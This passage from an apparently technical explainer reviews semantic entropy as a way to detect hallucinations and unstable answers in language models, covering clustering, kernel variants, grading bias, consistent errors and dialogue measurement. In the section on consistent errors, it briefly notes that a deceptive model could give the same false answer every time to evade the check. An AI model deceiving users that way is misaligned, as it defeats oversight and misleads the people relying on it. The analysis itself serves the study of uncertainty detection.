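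DeBERTa needs much less compute than a general model. Kuhn and colleagues point out that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token from the main model. DeBERTa also returns the same result every time, whereas a general model may not. But a general model can process a whole conversation and follow instructions about which differences matter. For dialogue, that flexibility is probably worth the extra compute, and any current model should be more accurate than GPT-3.5. Neither of the Oxford checks covered chat replies, so anyone measuring conversations should label a few hundred pairs from their own logs and count false splits and false merges separately.

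### How finely to cut

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the entailment test works as designed but the score is still misleading. When asked when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not the other way around, so the answers went into separate clusters and the method flagged a confabulation, although the reference answer was 1998. The paper includes three of the sampled answers, one with the year and two with the full date. Those three alone would score 0.64, or zero if the year and the date counted as the same answer.

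No general rule determines which is right. The exact day doesn't matter to a viewer who wonders roughly how old the service is, but it might matter to a lawyer checking a contract. People also disagree about such pairs. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that added detail makes a pair "neutral" rather than entailed, and cites evidence that annotators agree less often on neutral pairs than on entailments or contradictions.

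Splitting replies into finer clusters can only raise the entropy. When a cluster splits, the total grows by the cluster's share of the replies times the entropy of the split within it. Of Mara's ten replies about the glossy door, six recommend sanding, three primer, and one a liquid deglosser. If three of the six sanding replies specify fine paper and the other three coarse, treating them as separate clusters adds 0.6 bits, raising the entropy from about 1.3 bits to 1.9.

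| What counts as a different meaning | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sand | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| Which method to use | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Which method and which grade of paper | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 |

All three scores describe the same replies. A sensible criterion is whether the difference between two replies would change what the user does, and the judge's prompt should state it. Scores from different criteria aren't comparable, so the criterion has to stay the same for every turn.

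Loosening the entailment test also produces coarser clusters. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "12 June 1998", although the two full dates contradict each other. Whether all three answers end up in one cluster then depends on which comes first.

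### What dialogue adds

Replies in a conversation often leave out what the other person already knows. If Mara asks whether to buy the water-based primer or the oil-based one, "The second one" and "Go for oil-based" recommend the same primer. The judge needs her message to work out what "the second one" refers to and see that the replies match. The result on CoQA, whose questions are conversational, is mildly reassuring, but many of its answers were only a few words long.

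Sometimes the assistant asks a question instead of answering. "Is the old paint oil-based?" and "What kind of paint is on there now?" would get Mara to supply the same fact. But a question is neither true nor false, so entailment isn't defined for it. A classifier will still return a label, but there is little reason to trust that label. Two questions can instead go in one cluster if the same answer would settle both. A question and a piece of advice belong in different clusters even if both are sensible, because the conversation would continue differently after each.

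Whether two refusals count as the same depends on whether the reason for refusing matters. "I can't tell without seeing the door" invites the user to send a photograph, while "I'm not able to advise on that" ends the discussion. Someone counting how often users get an answer would group these replies together, but someone studying where conversations lead would keep them separate. If all ten replies refuse in the same way, the semantic entropy is zero, which correctly describes the spread within that turn but doesn't mean the model can answer the question.

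Advice is hard to compare by entailment because much of it comes as instructions, which aren't true or false. "Sand it first" and "You could give it a quick sand if you like" mention the same action, but the second makes it optional, so the user might well skip it. Expressions of sympathy can differ in literal meaning but serve the same purpose. "That sounds exhausting" and "I'm sorry, what a horrible week" don't entail each other, yet most people would take them as the same gesture. A judge that tests only for entailment could put ten kind remarks with no practical content into ten separate groups, which would give the highest possible semantic entropy.

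One option for questions, refusals, advice and sympathy is to have a language model first describe what each reply does, in a plain statement such as "The assistant recommends sanding" or "The assistant asks what paint is on the door". These statements can be true or false, so the entailment test applies again. The clusters can only reflect distinctions that the descriptions keep, so if a description drops "if you like", the judge can't tell optional advice from firm advice.

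Replies that make several claims are the hardest to compare. "Sand the door, prime it and apply two coats" and "Sand the door, prime it and apply one coat" agree on two points out of three, but the test only allows a yes or a no. Suppose a reply makes five independent claims, and for each one the model gives its usual version 90% of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Two replies would agree on all five only 37% of the time, so most pairs would count as different even though each claim is fairly stable.

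This happens well before replies reach paragraph length. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and number of clusters for Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, although the model's answers averaged only about four words across the paper's question sets. Once nearly every reply has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is close to its maximum whatever the replies say.

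### Splitting a long reply into claims

Farquhar and colleagues developed a procedure for longer texts and tried it on 21 short biographies by GPT-4. They first considered regenerating each sentence and measuring the entropy of the new versions. This failed because one version would describe the person's family and the next their profession. The model was uncertain about the order of the facts, not about the facts. Their solution was to ask about each fact separately:

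1. A language model lists the factual claims in the reply, one sentence each.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions to which the claim could be the answer. The prompt asks for three questions and runs twice, so there are six.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. Its prompt includes the user's request and the text that came before the claim.
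4. The judge clusters the three answers together with the original claim, and the discrete semantic entropy of these four items is the score for that question.
5. The score for the claim is the average over its six questions.

Suppose Mara's assistant claims that bonding primer sticks to gloss paint without sanding, and one of the questions is "What can you put on gloss paint without sanding it?" Two of the answers are bonding primer and one is liquid deglosser. Counting the original claim, three of the four items agree, so the question scores 0.56. If all four items agree for each of the other five questions, the average is only 0.09. The highest possible score for any question is ln 4, or 1.39.

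A separate rule covers refusals, which GPT-4 often gave. If more than half the answers to a question contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", the procedure sets the entropy to its maximum. Without this rule, three answers of "unknown" would form one cluster, and the model would look nearly certain. The rule makes sense for finding invented facts, because a model that can't answer a question about its own claim may well have made the claim up. It makes less sense for measuring instability, since an assistant that always declines to answer is consistent. String matching is also crude. It misses "I can't help with that" and counts "The artist is unknown" as a refusal even when that is the correct answer.

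Errors can enter at each step. The researchers agreed with the list of claims in every case, but they tested biographies, which consist mostly of facts. A prompt for factual claims may skip the advice in a chat reply. The researchers name question-writing as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss the point of the claim. For example, "What should you do before painting a door?" might produce "Remove the handle" three times when the claim was about a different step. The original claim would then be alone in its cluster, and the question would score 0.56 although the model's answers never varied. Running the question-writing prompt twice helps by covering more aspects of the claim. The judge also makes mistakes, and averaging can hide a high score from the one question that exposed real doubt.

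This takes considerable computation because each claim needs 18 new answers. A reply with eight claims needs 144, plus the calls that write questions and compare answers.

The procedure also measures something different, because it starts from one reply and tests whether the model would repeat the claims in it. Mara's assistant might recommend sanding in six replies out of ten and give the same facts about sandpaper in all six. Every factual claim would then get a low score, and the split over whether to sand might never show up. To measure that split, it is simpler to sample whole replies, ask the same question of each ("Does this reply tell her to sand?") and cluster the answers, though this only works if someone knows in advance which question matters.

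### Measuring degrees of similarity

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that clustering treats sameness of meaning as all or nothing, symmetric and transitive. This is a strong assumption, and several newer methods drop the all-or-nothing part and use degrees of similarity instead.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), observe that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method begins with a score for every pair of replies. Each direction of the entailment test contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. These scores are the weights of a network that links the replies, and a standard formula, the heat kernel, spreads similarity along the links. The result is a table of similarities called a kernel. The method rescales it so that its diagonal adds up to one, then finds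 its eigenvalues, which are numbers that behave like the shares of separate meanings. Kernel language entropy is the ordinary entropy of those numbers:

KLE = −Σ λ ln λ, over every eigenvalue λ

For two replies with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 when the replies mean the same thing (s = 1) and 0.69 when their meanings are unrelated (s = 0), the same values clustering would give. A similarity of 0.5, which might suit "1998" and "1 October 1998", gives an entropy of 0.56. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly for any set of clusters, so their measure generalises semantic entropy.

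In tests of 12 models on five question sets, the heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, it scored 0.84 and semantic entropy scored 0.77. But when Nguyen and colleagues averaged results over five question sets, the heat-kernel version was level with discrete semantic entropy for two models and slightly worse for four.

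Nguyen and colleagues' own measure, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), uses pairwise similarity directly:

SNNE = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp[f(sᵢ, sⱼ)/τ]

Here f is the similarity of two replies and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. For each reply, the inner sum is large if other replies resemble it and small if they don't. SNNE's average AUROC over five question sets was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than semantic entropy's for each of six models.

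The score uses a different scale from the usual one. With f between 0 and 1 and τ at 1, ten identical replies score −3.30 and ten with nothing in common score −2.46. More importantly for dialogue, the main experiments used ROUGE-L as f, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. "Sand the door before painting" and "Never sand the door before painting" give opposite advice but have a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.91. The tests also graded answers by word overlap with a reference, which may have favoured a score built on word overlap. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test replies of more than one sentence.

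Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let a reply belong partly to several groups. They combine entailment scores with the similarity of embeddings, use the result to give each reply a degree of membership in each group, and build a kernel from the groups' average embeddings. They then replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

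Uα = [1/(1 − α)] ln Σ λᵅ

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy, and a higher α gives common meanings more influence. Applying the measure directly to Mara's shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with an α of 2 gives 0.78, compared with 0.90 for ordinary entropy.

Their method had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and question set. On average it beat semantic entropy by 0.008 to 0.026, depending on the model. But much of the gain doesn't seem to require such a complex method. A baseline that just averages the similarity between replies came within 0.007 of their method on every model. They also picked α = 2 because it did best for their smallest model on the same four question sets used for the main results. With α close to 1, that model's average was 0.796, slightly below the 0.801 for plain semantic entropy.

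All these gains were measured on short answers, and Li and Du leave dialogue to future work. Graded similarity should help more with chat replies, which often agree in part, but only if the similarity measure can distinguish important differences from trivial ones. It also loses the distinct groups that make hard clustering easy to interpret. With hard clusters, someone who sees a high score for Mara's turn can look at the three groups and find that the replies disagree about sanding. McCabe and colleagues similarly warn that the kernel and nearest-neighbour methods are harder to interpret and leave more settings to choose.

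## How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers, and which it misses

Most evidence on semantic entropy comes from tests in which researchers ask a model questions with known answers, compute the semantic entropy for each, and check whether the questions it got wrong have higher scores than the ones it got right. On short factual questions, they usually do. But some wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and many high scores are unrelated to error.

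### The 2023 experiment

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. Each CoQA prompt contained a passage, the earlier questions and reference answers from a conversation about it, and the new question. For TriviaQA, the model had no source text and had to rely on what it had learned in training.

An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the word sequences it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3. By that standard, the largest model answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions and 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA.

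Semantic entropy scored only slightly higher than the best simpler method, length-normalised entropy, which uses token probabilities and ignores meaning. Length-normalised entropy scored 0.75 and 0.80. Many of the answers were only a few words long, so the clustering had little variation in wording to remove.

The average number of meaning clusters among ten replies helps to explain the results. On TriviaQA, it was 3.89 for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, the two averages were much closer, at 1.77 and 1.27. Since every question has at least one cluster, an average of 1.77 means that at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions had exactly one. For those questions, all ten replies had the same meaning, so semantic entropy calculated from the number of replies in each cluster would be zero.

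The number of clusters alone had an AUROC of 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.77 for the full score. Much of the difference probably comes from token probabilities, which the 2023 formula uses even when all the replies fall in one cluster. The 0.66 figure is therefore more relevant for someone interested in how much the meaning of a reply varies.

### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one Mistral model. They ran each model on five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, questions typed into Google and elementary math word problems, with 400 test questions for each of the 30 pairings. The prompt asked for a full sentence, and GPT-4 checked whether the answer matched the reference. The researchers withheld the source passages that some of the datasets provide because the models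 made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" compares semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy is entropy over wordings, calculated from length-normalised token probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when prompted with a list of its own sampled answers and a question about whether the main one is true. The prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples. Embedding regression is a simple classifier, trained on questions with known answers, that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly.

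| Method | Average AUROC over 30 pairings |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead over token-based scores is much larger than in 2023. The models and the formula had also changed, but the use of full sentences probably explains part of the increase, since they offer more ways to say the same thing. If so, the lead should be even larger for chat replies, provided the judge can cluster them properly.

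The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as the models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive in very capable models. Embedding regression got worse when it was trained and tested on different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

They also measured how much accuracy a system would gain by declining to answer its most uncertain questions. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and the system drops the 20 with the highest semantic entropy. If the model got 15 of those wrong, it is right on 65 of the remaining 80, or 81%, which is called the rejection accuracy at 80%. The average rejection accuracy over all possible cut-offs was again highest for semantic entropy. Unlike AUROC, this average depends heavily on the model's original accuracy,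 so it is not a good way to compare different models.

The last experiment used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but not much other coverage online. The researchers extracted 150 claims and found 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy, computed with the claim-by-claim procedure, had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had the best rejection accuracy until the system had dropped 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. But with only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, even if one treats claims from the same biography as independent.

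### Results since 2024

The advantage has mostly held on short factual questions, though not in every test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared six methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three datasets of about 4,000 questions each and GPT-4o mini as the grader. Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC for both models, 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Perplexity came second on Llama, with 0.73. It measures how improbable the tokens of one answer were, so it requires no extra samples. When the prompt included five example answers, perplexity scored 0.78 on Llama and semantic entropy 0.77. The examples made the format of the answers more uniform, which may have left fewer differences in wording for semantic entropy to discount.

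Medicine is a harder test. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs for small open models on trivia, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and a set called MedicalQA:

| Model and score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, probability of the answer | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
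| Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

For Llama, semantic entropy was far better than the answer's probability at finding wrong answers on trivia, but no better on MedicalQA. The model got only 22% of the MedicalQA questions right, so it may often have given the same wrong answer consistently. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87 for Llama on MedicalQA, but a random ordering would score about 0.78 because 78% of the answers were wrong.

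*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses eight datasets, including CoQA. For one of the small models tested, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 on CoQA, or 0.61 when computed from counts alone. On questions from Google, neither semantic entropy nor length-normalised entropy did better than guessing. On the elementary mathematics problems, semantic entropy beat every other method, with an AUROC of 0.75. The results depend a great deal on the model and the questions.

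The models named here have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial assistants. We can't tell from their results how well semantic entropy would detect errors in an assistant like Mara's.

*BEACON* (2026) reports a less favourable result for semantic entropy, an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.82 for its own method. That method combines 31 features, including semantic entropy. The comparison uses BEACON's best run on a benchmark its developers built, so the gap may well be smaller elsewhere. Still, a combination of signals plausibly works better than disagreement between replies alone, because some errors involve no disagreement.

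### How grading affects the scores

An AUROC depends on someone, or some program, deciding which answers are wrong. Suppose a share *a* of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share *b* of those marked right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Random grading errors make every method look worse than it is. If the true AUROC is 0.79 and one label in ten is wrong in each class, the measured value is 0.73. Errors that are related to the score are a bigger problem, because they can make a bad method look good.

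Answer length can distort measurements of how well a method finds wrong answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". The two share one word out of six, so the usual version of ROUGE-L gives 2/7, or 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong, whereas "It's Paris" scores 0.67 and counts as right. A method that assigns more uncertainty to long answers will then appear to detect errors, even if it is only responding to length.

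*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes this shared bias and tests it by using answer length as an uncertainty score. Length did about as well as actual uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or embeddings, but it came last when the grader was a language model.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the same problem by grading each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with a language model. Its headline finding is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity on Mistral when the grader changed. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 31% below the original value. The 45.9% comes from dividing by the lower score. The drop is large either way, and 0.584 is not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

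Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average rose by 0.01 on Llama and fell by 0.07 on Mistral. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the model's internal states are across samples, was ahead of semantic entropy on both models under ROUGE-L but behind it on both when a language model was the grader. This suggests that the flawed ROUGE-L grading had favoured some competing methods more than it favoured semantic entropy.

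Two human checks gave different results on how well ROUGE-L grades answers. In a check of 200 answers for *The Illusion of Progress*, only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged as errors were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the language model. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues had checked 200 answers per dataset by hand and found that ROUGE-L agreed with them on 89% of CoQA answers and 96% of TriviaQA answers. The later check deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so it makes both look worse than they would on a random sample. The 2023 answers were also short, which suits ROUGE-L.

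The choice of grader can still determine which method scores higher when results are close. When Kuhn and colleagues required exact matches on CoQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.675, almost level with 0.673 for length-normalised entropy. They consider exact matching too strict for that dataset. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows how much freedom a researcher has by choosing, for each method, the grader that most improves its ranking. The 0.790 from 2024 is less open to this objection because GPT-4 graded the answers on their meaning. However, the clustering step also compares answers by meaning, so the grader and the clustering judge could share some mistakes.

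*The Illusion of Progress* also claims that simple measures of answer length, such as the mean and standard deviation, can match or beat semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with the finding that length came last under a language-model grader, but the two papers tested slightly different things. A standard deviation requires several answers to the same question. If a model gives a different answer each time, those answers will often differ in length, so the standard deviation partly captures the same disagreement as semantic entropy.

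*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found some evidence that uncertainty methods do more than track response length. In the one dataset where responses varied greatly in length, the share containing hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest for one model. But the uncertainty methods showed no regular dependence on length, and length didn't explain every method's performance. This is only mildly reassuring for chat, because a longer reply gives semantic entropy more opportunities to split clusters. Any test on chat replies should report how well length alone predicts hallucinations.

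### Consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues treat consistent errors as a separate problem from confabulation and write that their method "does not guarantee factuality". Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that the method doesn't protect against a model capable of deception. Such a model could give the same false answer every time.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains why a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. The entropy of the answers would represent the model's real uncertainty only if its training data matched the world and it had learned that data without bias. A common misconception violates the first condition. If nearly every text the model has read repeats the same mistake, learning those texts well makes the model more certain of it.

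Tan and colleagues measured the size of this blind spot. For each of four models, they compared right answers with consistent errors and, separately, with errors that varied between samples. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA are typical:

| Method | AUROC on consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.62 | 0.85 |
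| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The same classifier with a second model added | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Across the four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others. Part of that gap follows from the definition of a consistent error, because the researchers sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed. If entropy is calculated by counting replies in those same samples, a consistent error always has zero entropy. It can tie with a right answer that is also unanimous, but it can never have higher entropy than a right answer, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The values slightly above 0.5 presumably come from using token probabilities or new samples.

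Every other method also did worse on consistent errors, even the classifier trained on the model's internal state. A model's own signals may therefore not be enough to distinguish these errors from right answers.

These figures also help to interpret the overall AUROC. It is an average over all the errors in the test, so if a share *w* of them are consistent,

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC on consistent errors) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on other errors)

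With Llama's figures, the overall AUROC is 0.84 if a fifth of the errors are consistent and 0.72 if half are. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' argument that their AUROC of 0.790 understates how well the method finds confabulations, because the test also included errors the method was not meant to catch. By the same calculation, the overall AUROC will fall if newer models mainly eliminate inconsistent errors, as the trend with model size suggests.

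"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" also argues that confabulations must be a major category of error, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can detect other kinds of error too. This is weaker evidence. Embedding regression was a simple classifier trained on few questions, and it may have lost because it wasn't very good.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose adding a second model, since models often make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier uses the second model's internal state to predict whether the answer is likely to be wrong.

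One test used classifiers to detect consistent errors in answers written by Qwen2.5 7B. A classifier using only Qwen's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.83. One using only the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.87, and combining the two added less than 0.01. In principle, then, one could use an open model to check a commercial assistant's answers without access to the assistant's internal state. The classifier needs training answers labelled right or wrong, which may be hard to obtain for advice.

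### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A consistent error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knew the answer, gave a wrong one and appeared certain of it. They applied three checks:

1. The model answers the question correctly in one greedy reply and five sampled ones.
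2. Given the same question in a different setting, it answers wrongly.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

One setting was a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a difficult test and only need to pass. Each prompt also contained an example question with a correct answer.

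The researchers tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on trivia and on questions from Google. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. Confident errors appeared with all three measures. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers passed the third check, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

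The semantic entropy results deserve some caution, because the paper prints the flawed unweighted formula from 2023. The finding doesn't depend on that formula, since the other two measures don't use it. Another weakness is that the Alice and Bob text says Bob only needs to pass, so a model continuing the story might give wrong answers because they fit the character. The child's message contains no such hint, but it also produced confident errors.

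The same questions produced confident errors in both settings more often than chance would predict. With semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap between the two groups of errors (the number of questions in both, divided by the number in at least one) was 7% to 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for random selections of errors. Most of the confident errors still occurred in only one of the settings. *HACK* (2025) uses the same three checks, calls the problem "certainty misalignment" and also finds that these errors form a consistent subset.

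In dialogue, the text before a question can change the answer without making the samples disagree. Suppose Mara asks about her glossy door after a long story about her daughter's school project, and all ten replies give the same wrong advice. If she had asked the question on its own, all ten might have been right. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases, so one would have to compare answers across different histories to find the problem. Farquhar and colleagues propose a similar check, a kind of cross-examination that varies the input, for example by rephrasing the question.

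Simhi and colleagues also give some evidence on whether chat training narrows the range of answers. In the child's setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Llama and Gemma showed a similar pattern. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first token of a wrong answer will start most of its samples with that token, so semantic entropy is likely to be low.

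This evidence is only indirect, because it concerns questions the model knew, asked in an unusual setting, and the probability of the first token rather than the spread of meanings. A better test would compute semantic entropy for the same ordinary questions before and after chat training. All six models in the 2024 experiment were instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy still reached 0.790, so tuning doesn't eliminate the useful variation. Chat training probably makes some errors harder to detect, but how many is unclear.

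### Requests with many good answers

High semantic entropy can be as misleading as low. If Mara asks when her house was built and ten samples give ten different years, at most one can be right. If she asks for a name for her kitten and ten samples give ten different names, the score is the same, even though all the names might be good.

The score is the same because semantic entropy records only whether two replies differ in meaning, not how. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that answers with different meanings may be compatible, contradict each other, or say the same thing more or less precisely, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The paper proposes using these logical relations instead of treating every difference alike.

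A simple version of this idea is to check whether two replies could both be acceptable. Judges that return "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" already provide some of the information needed, but the usual clustering treats "neutral" and "contradiction" the same. Two different names for the kitten would not contradict each other, but two different years for the house would.

Standard benchmarks barely test this weakness, because most of their questions have one accepted answer or a short list of them. A log of real conversations would contain many open requests. Suppose three in ten of the acceptable replies in such a log answered open requests and had higher semantic entropy than every wrong answer. If the AUROC was 0.79 for the remaining replies, it would be 0.55 for the whole log. Anyone using semantic entropy to find errors in chat would therefore need to separate factual questions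 from open requests before using the scores.

The high score for the kitten's name is correct as a measure of instability. The name Mara receives depends on chance, and a second user would probably get a different one, but this variation doesn't need fixing.

### Ambiguous questions

Sometimes the replies disagree because the question has more than one reading. Suppose Mara's conversation has covered both primer and paint, and she asks, "How long should I leave it?" Half the replies are about the primer and give four hours. The other half are about the paint, and of those, four in five give sixteen hours and one in five gives twenty-four. The three answers have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.94.

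One can divide this total into two parts. If z stands for the reading of the question,

total entropy = average entropy within each reading + information the answer gives about z

The entropy is 0 for the primer and 0.50 for the paint, so the average within readings is 0.25. The remaining 0.69 comes from the ambiguity. If Mara had said which one she meant, most of the uncertainty would have disappeared, even if the model had no more information about paint.

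Researchers often call uncertainty that comes from the question or the data "aleatoric", and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge "epistemic". Farquhar and colleagues say they don't separate the two. The terms can be confusing because *Semantic Energy* uses "aleatoric" for randomness in the model's generation process.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which is about medical questions, cites earlier evidence that methods for estimating total uncertainty get considerably worse when questions are ambiguous. It describes a way to measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the question: generate several clarified versions and see how much the answers vary between them. For Mara, the clarified versions would be "How long should I leave the primer?" and "How long should I leave the paint?" This requires a full set of samples for each version, and the paper notes that medical systems have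 to answer quickly.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to several uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset tested. The best AUROC was 0.90, on TriviaQA. All the questions were in English, and the researchers leave obtaining the ambiguity labels without supervision to future work.

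Ambiguity is probably more common in conversation than in a benchmark, because people rely on earlier messages to make their meaning clear. Those messages may also resolve the ambiguity. If Mara had only mentioned primer so far, "it" in "How long should I leave it?" would clearly mean the primer. Measuring semantic entropy without the history would then overstate the assistant's uncertainty.

### Long solutions

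Semantic entropy has rarely been tested on long chains of reasoning. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues point out in *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) that the only mathematics in the 2024 study came from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. Longer solutions are harder to cluster by meaning, because two solutions may differ only in the last step and reach different answers, or use entirely different methods and reach the same answer.

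Muhammed and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. They tested methods that compare several responses, though not semantic entropy, and found them good at catching wrong solutions but often unable to recognise right ones. Semantic entropy could easily have the same trouble if a judge treats two correct derivations as different in meaning.

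Clustering only the final answers solves this problem if the answer is all that matters, but it hides mistakes in the working. Among the solutions that Muhammed and colleagues graded, 38 of the 175 that reached the right answer (22%) contained a faulty step. A tutoring assistant could give the same correct answer ten times, with a different and sometimes invalid explanation each time, and the semantic entropy of the final answers would still be zero.

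Clustering the whole explanation has the opposite problem. Each long reply tends to form its own cluster, so sound and faulty explanations would both receive the maximum entropy score.

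## Measuring a conversation turn by turn

Semantic entropy describes a single turn. Computing it at each of the model's turns gives an entropy series, SE(x₁), SE(x₂) and so on, where xₜ is the history just before the model's reply at turn t. Each value is calculated as it would be for a single reply, but one also has to decide what to ask at each turn, which history to sample from and how to summarise the values. Even a carefully built series can fail to show a complete reversal of the answer, so a second measure is needed to compare the answers at different turns.

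### The assistant's own replies or a fixed test question

The simplest series uses the assistant's own replies, with ten sampled at each turn in response to the user's latest message. This captures the variation that users face, and nobody has to decide beforehand which issue matters. *ERGO* builds its token-entropy series this way.

Raw semantic entropy values aren't comparable between turns that ask different questions. Suppose Mara asks what colour to paint her door, and ten replies name eight colours, two of them twice. The semantic entropy is 2.03. She then asks whether she can use a brush, all ten replies say yes, and the entropy drops to zero. It drops because the second question has fewer possible answers, not because the assistant has become more stable. Differences in reply length also distort the comparison.

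Dividing by the maximum possible entropy helps only if the number of possible answers is known, and open conversation usually has no list of candidates to count. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does have such a list, because it tries to work out which of 300 products or films a user wants. The assistant keeps a probability for each candidate, removes those that conflict with the user's answers, and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number remaining. The resulting score can rise when the entropy falls. An entropy of 1.5 over 300 candidates gives a score of 0.26. If the user's next answer leaves four equally likely candidates, the entropy falls to 1.39 but the score rises to 1.

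A fixed test question avoids the problem. At each turn, the evaluator copies the history, adds the same question ("Should Mara sand the door before painting it?"), samples ten answers, and deletes the copy. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) used this design in a guessing game. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model which item it had picked, using a separate branch that contained the whole dialogue. Keeping the question and answer out of the main dialogue mattered because the models' choices shifted unless the context stated them, so recording the answers could have created the stability the researchers wanted to test.

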